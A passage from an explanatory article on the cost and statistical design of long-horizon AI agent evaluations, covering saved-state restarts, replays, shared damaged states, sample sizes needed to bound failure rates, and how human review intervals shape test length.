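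**Saved states** let evaluators pay only for the part of a run they care about. At Fable 5's July price, a simulated day in CEO-Bench costs about 53 cents, if spending is even throughout the run. Four weeks from a saved state would then cost about $15, so the price of one full run would buy almost 18 continuations. The harness already clears the conversation every week, so a restart at the start of a week needs only the company, the agent's files and the state of the simulator. It would usually be better to restart several companies a few times each, because 18 restarts of one company provide evidence about only that company.

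Some checks need no new model calls. Yan and colleagues replayed all 53 markets from the agents' recorded decisions and got the same final states. They also recalculated the main scores without the value of unsold stock, and the ranking didn't change. Replays are a cheap way to find errors in a simulator or test a new scoring rule, but they can't show what an agent would have done under different rules, because the recorded decisions stay the same.

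**A shared damaged state** makes the inherited problem identical for every agent, much as SWE-bench does with clean code. For example, evaluators could give ten models the same faulty ledger and count how many find the false entry before closing the next month. Combined with clean-start results, this could also provide a rough forecast of a long run. Suppose each step damages a sound state with probability $f$ and repairs a damaged one with probability $r$. The share of steps that begin with damage eventually settles at

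$$\frac{f}{f+r}$$

If $f$ is 5%, about 9% of steps begin with damage when $r$ is 50%, and half do when $r$ is 5%. Evaluators could measure both probabilities in parallel and use a few long runs to check the forecast. The forecast would be too optimistic if damage made further damage more likely or if old faults became harder to repair.

**More regression tests** take more computing time but add no model fees, because they run after the agent has finished. Long sequences are still needed even with a thorough set of tests. SWE-Milestone already reruns thousands of old tests per milestone, and agents still did well from a clean start. Testing every edit more thoroughly would not have revealed how far their scores fell when they had to work with the faults left by earlier edits.

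### Which design suits which purpose?

Comparing models requires many independent sequences, which cost less to run on SlopCodeBench (about $8 per problem with GPT 5.5) than on CEO-Bench. The number of separate tasks also matters in ordinary benchmarks. The leading model in Google's *Android Bench* had an interval of 79.9% to 88.8% on 100 tasks with five runs each. The newer version has 30 longer tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's interval on it is 13.3% to 42.0%, although part of the difference in width arises because success rates near 85% vary less than rates near 28%.

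Short sequences can still rank models wrongly, as the document-editing results showed. A sensible compromise is to run all the models on many short sequences and the top few on fewer long ones. Evaluators should decide in advance when to add runs, since stopping as soon as a model they favour takes the lead would exaggerate its advantage.

Comparisons within a run are a better use of money when the goal is to find what caused a failure. Ten more complete runs of GPT-5.6 Sol in CEO-Bench would give a better estimate of how often it goes bankrupt but would not isolate the decisions responsible. Restarting its failing company from points before and after a suspect decision would be more useful, and paired histories can serve the same purpose in coding tests.

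Deployment decisions depend more on the rate of serious failures than on the average score or the best run. In Mercor's repeated trials, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 21.5% of the accounting tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model solved more than 2.6% of them all eight times.

Three runs without a failure are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Qwen 3.7 Max avoided bankruptcy in all three of its CEO-Bench runs, but an agent that went bankrupt 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of surviving three runs ($0.37^3$). To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, evaluators would need 59 independent runs without a failure, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. At $265 each, these would cost about $15,600. The runs would also have to use the model and harness that the company plans to deploy, on tasks similar to the company's own work.

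That expense is justified only if the results could change whether the agent is deployed. If the tests had a 10% chance of stopping a deployment that would otherwise lose $500,000, they would be worth up to $50,000.

A company can also use a shorter test if it checks the agent's work more often. If an engineer reviews the code after every five changes and can restore an earlier version, a five-change test covers most of what the agent could do before someone intervenes. The evaluators would then need to measure how much damage the engineer misses, because the agent would start its next five changes from the damaged code.
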